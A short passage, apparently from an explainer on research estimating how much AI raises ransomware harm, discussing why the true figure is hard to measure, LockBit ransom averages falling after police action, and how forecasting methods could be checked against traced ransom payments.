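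The true value of that number may never be known. Criminals don't publish their failed attempts, victims often keep quiet, and nobody counts attacks by gangs of about ten people on companies of a particular size. Ransom amounts also change for reasons unrelated to AI. LockBit's affiliates received about $30,000 per ransom on average in 2024 and about $5,000 in 2025, after police disrupted the group. A drop that large could hide a substantial increase due to AI.

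The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. A broader quantity would be easier to check. One panel could directly estimate the total ransom payments that blockchain analysts will trace next year, while another calculated the same total from estimates of the number of gangs, attempts, successes and payments. One year's result could be luck, but several years of results would show which method was usually closer.
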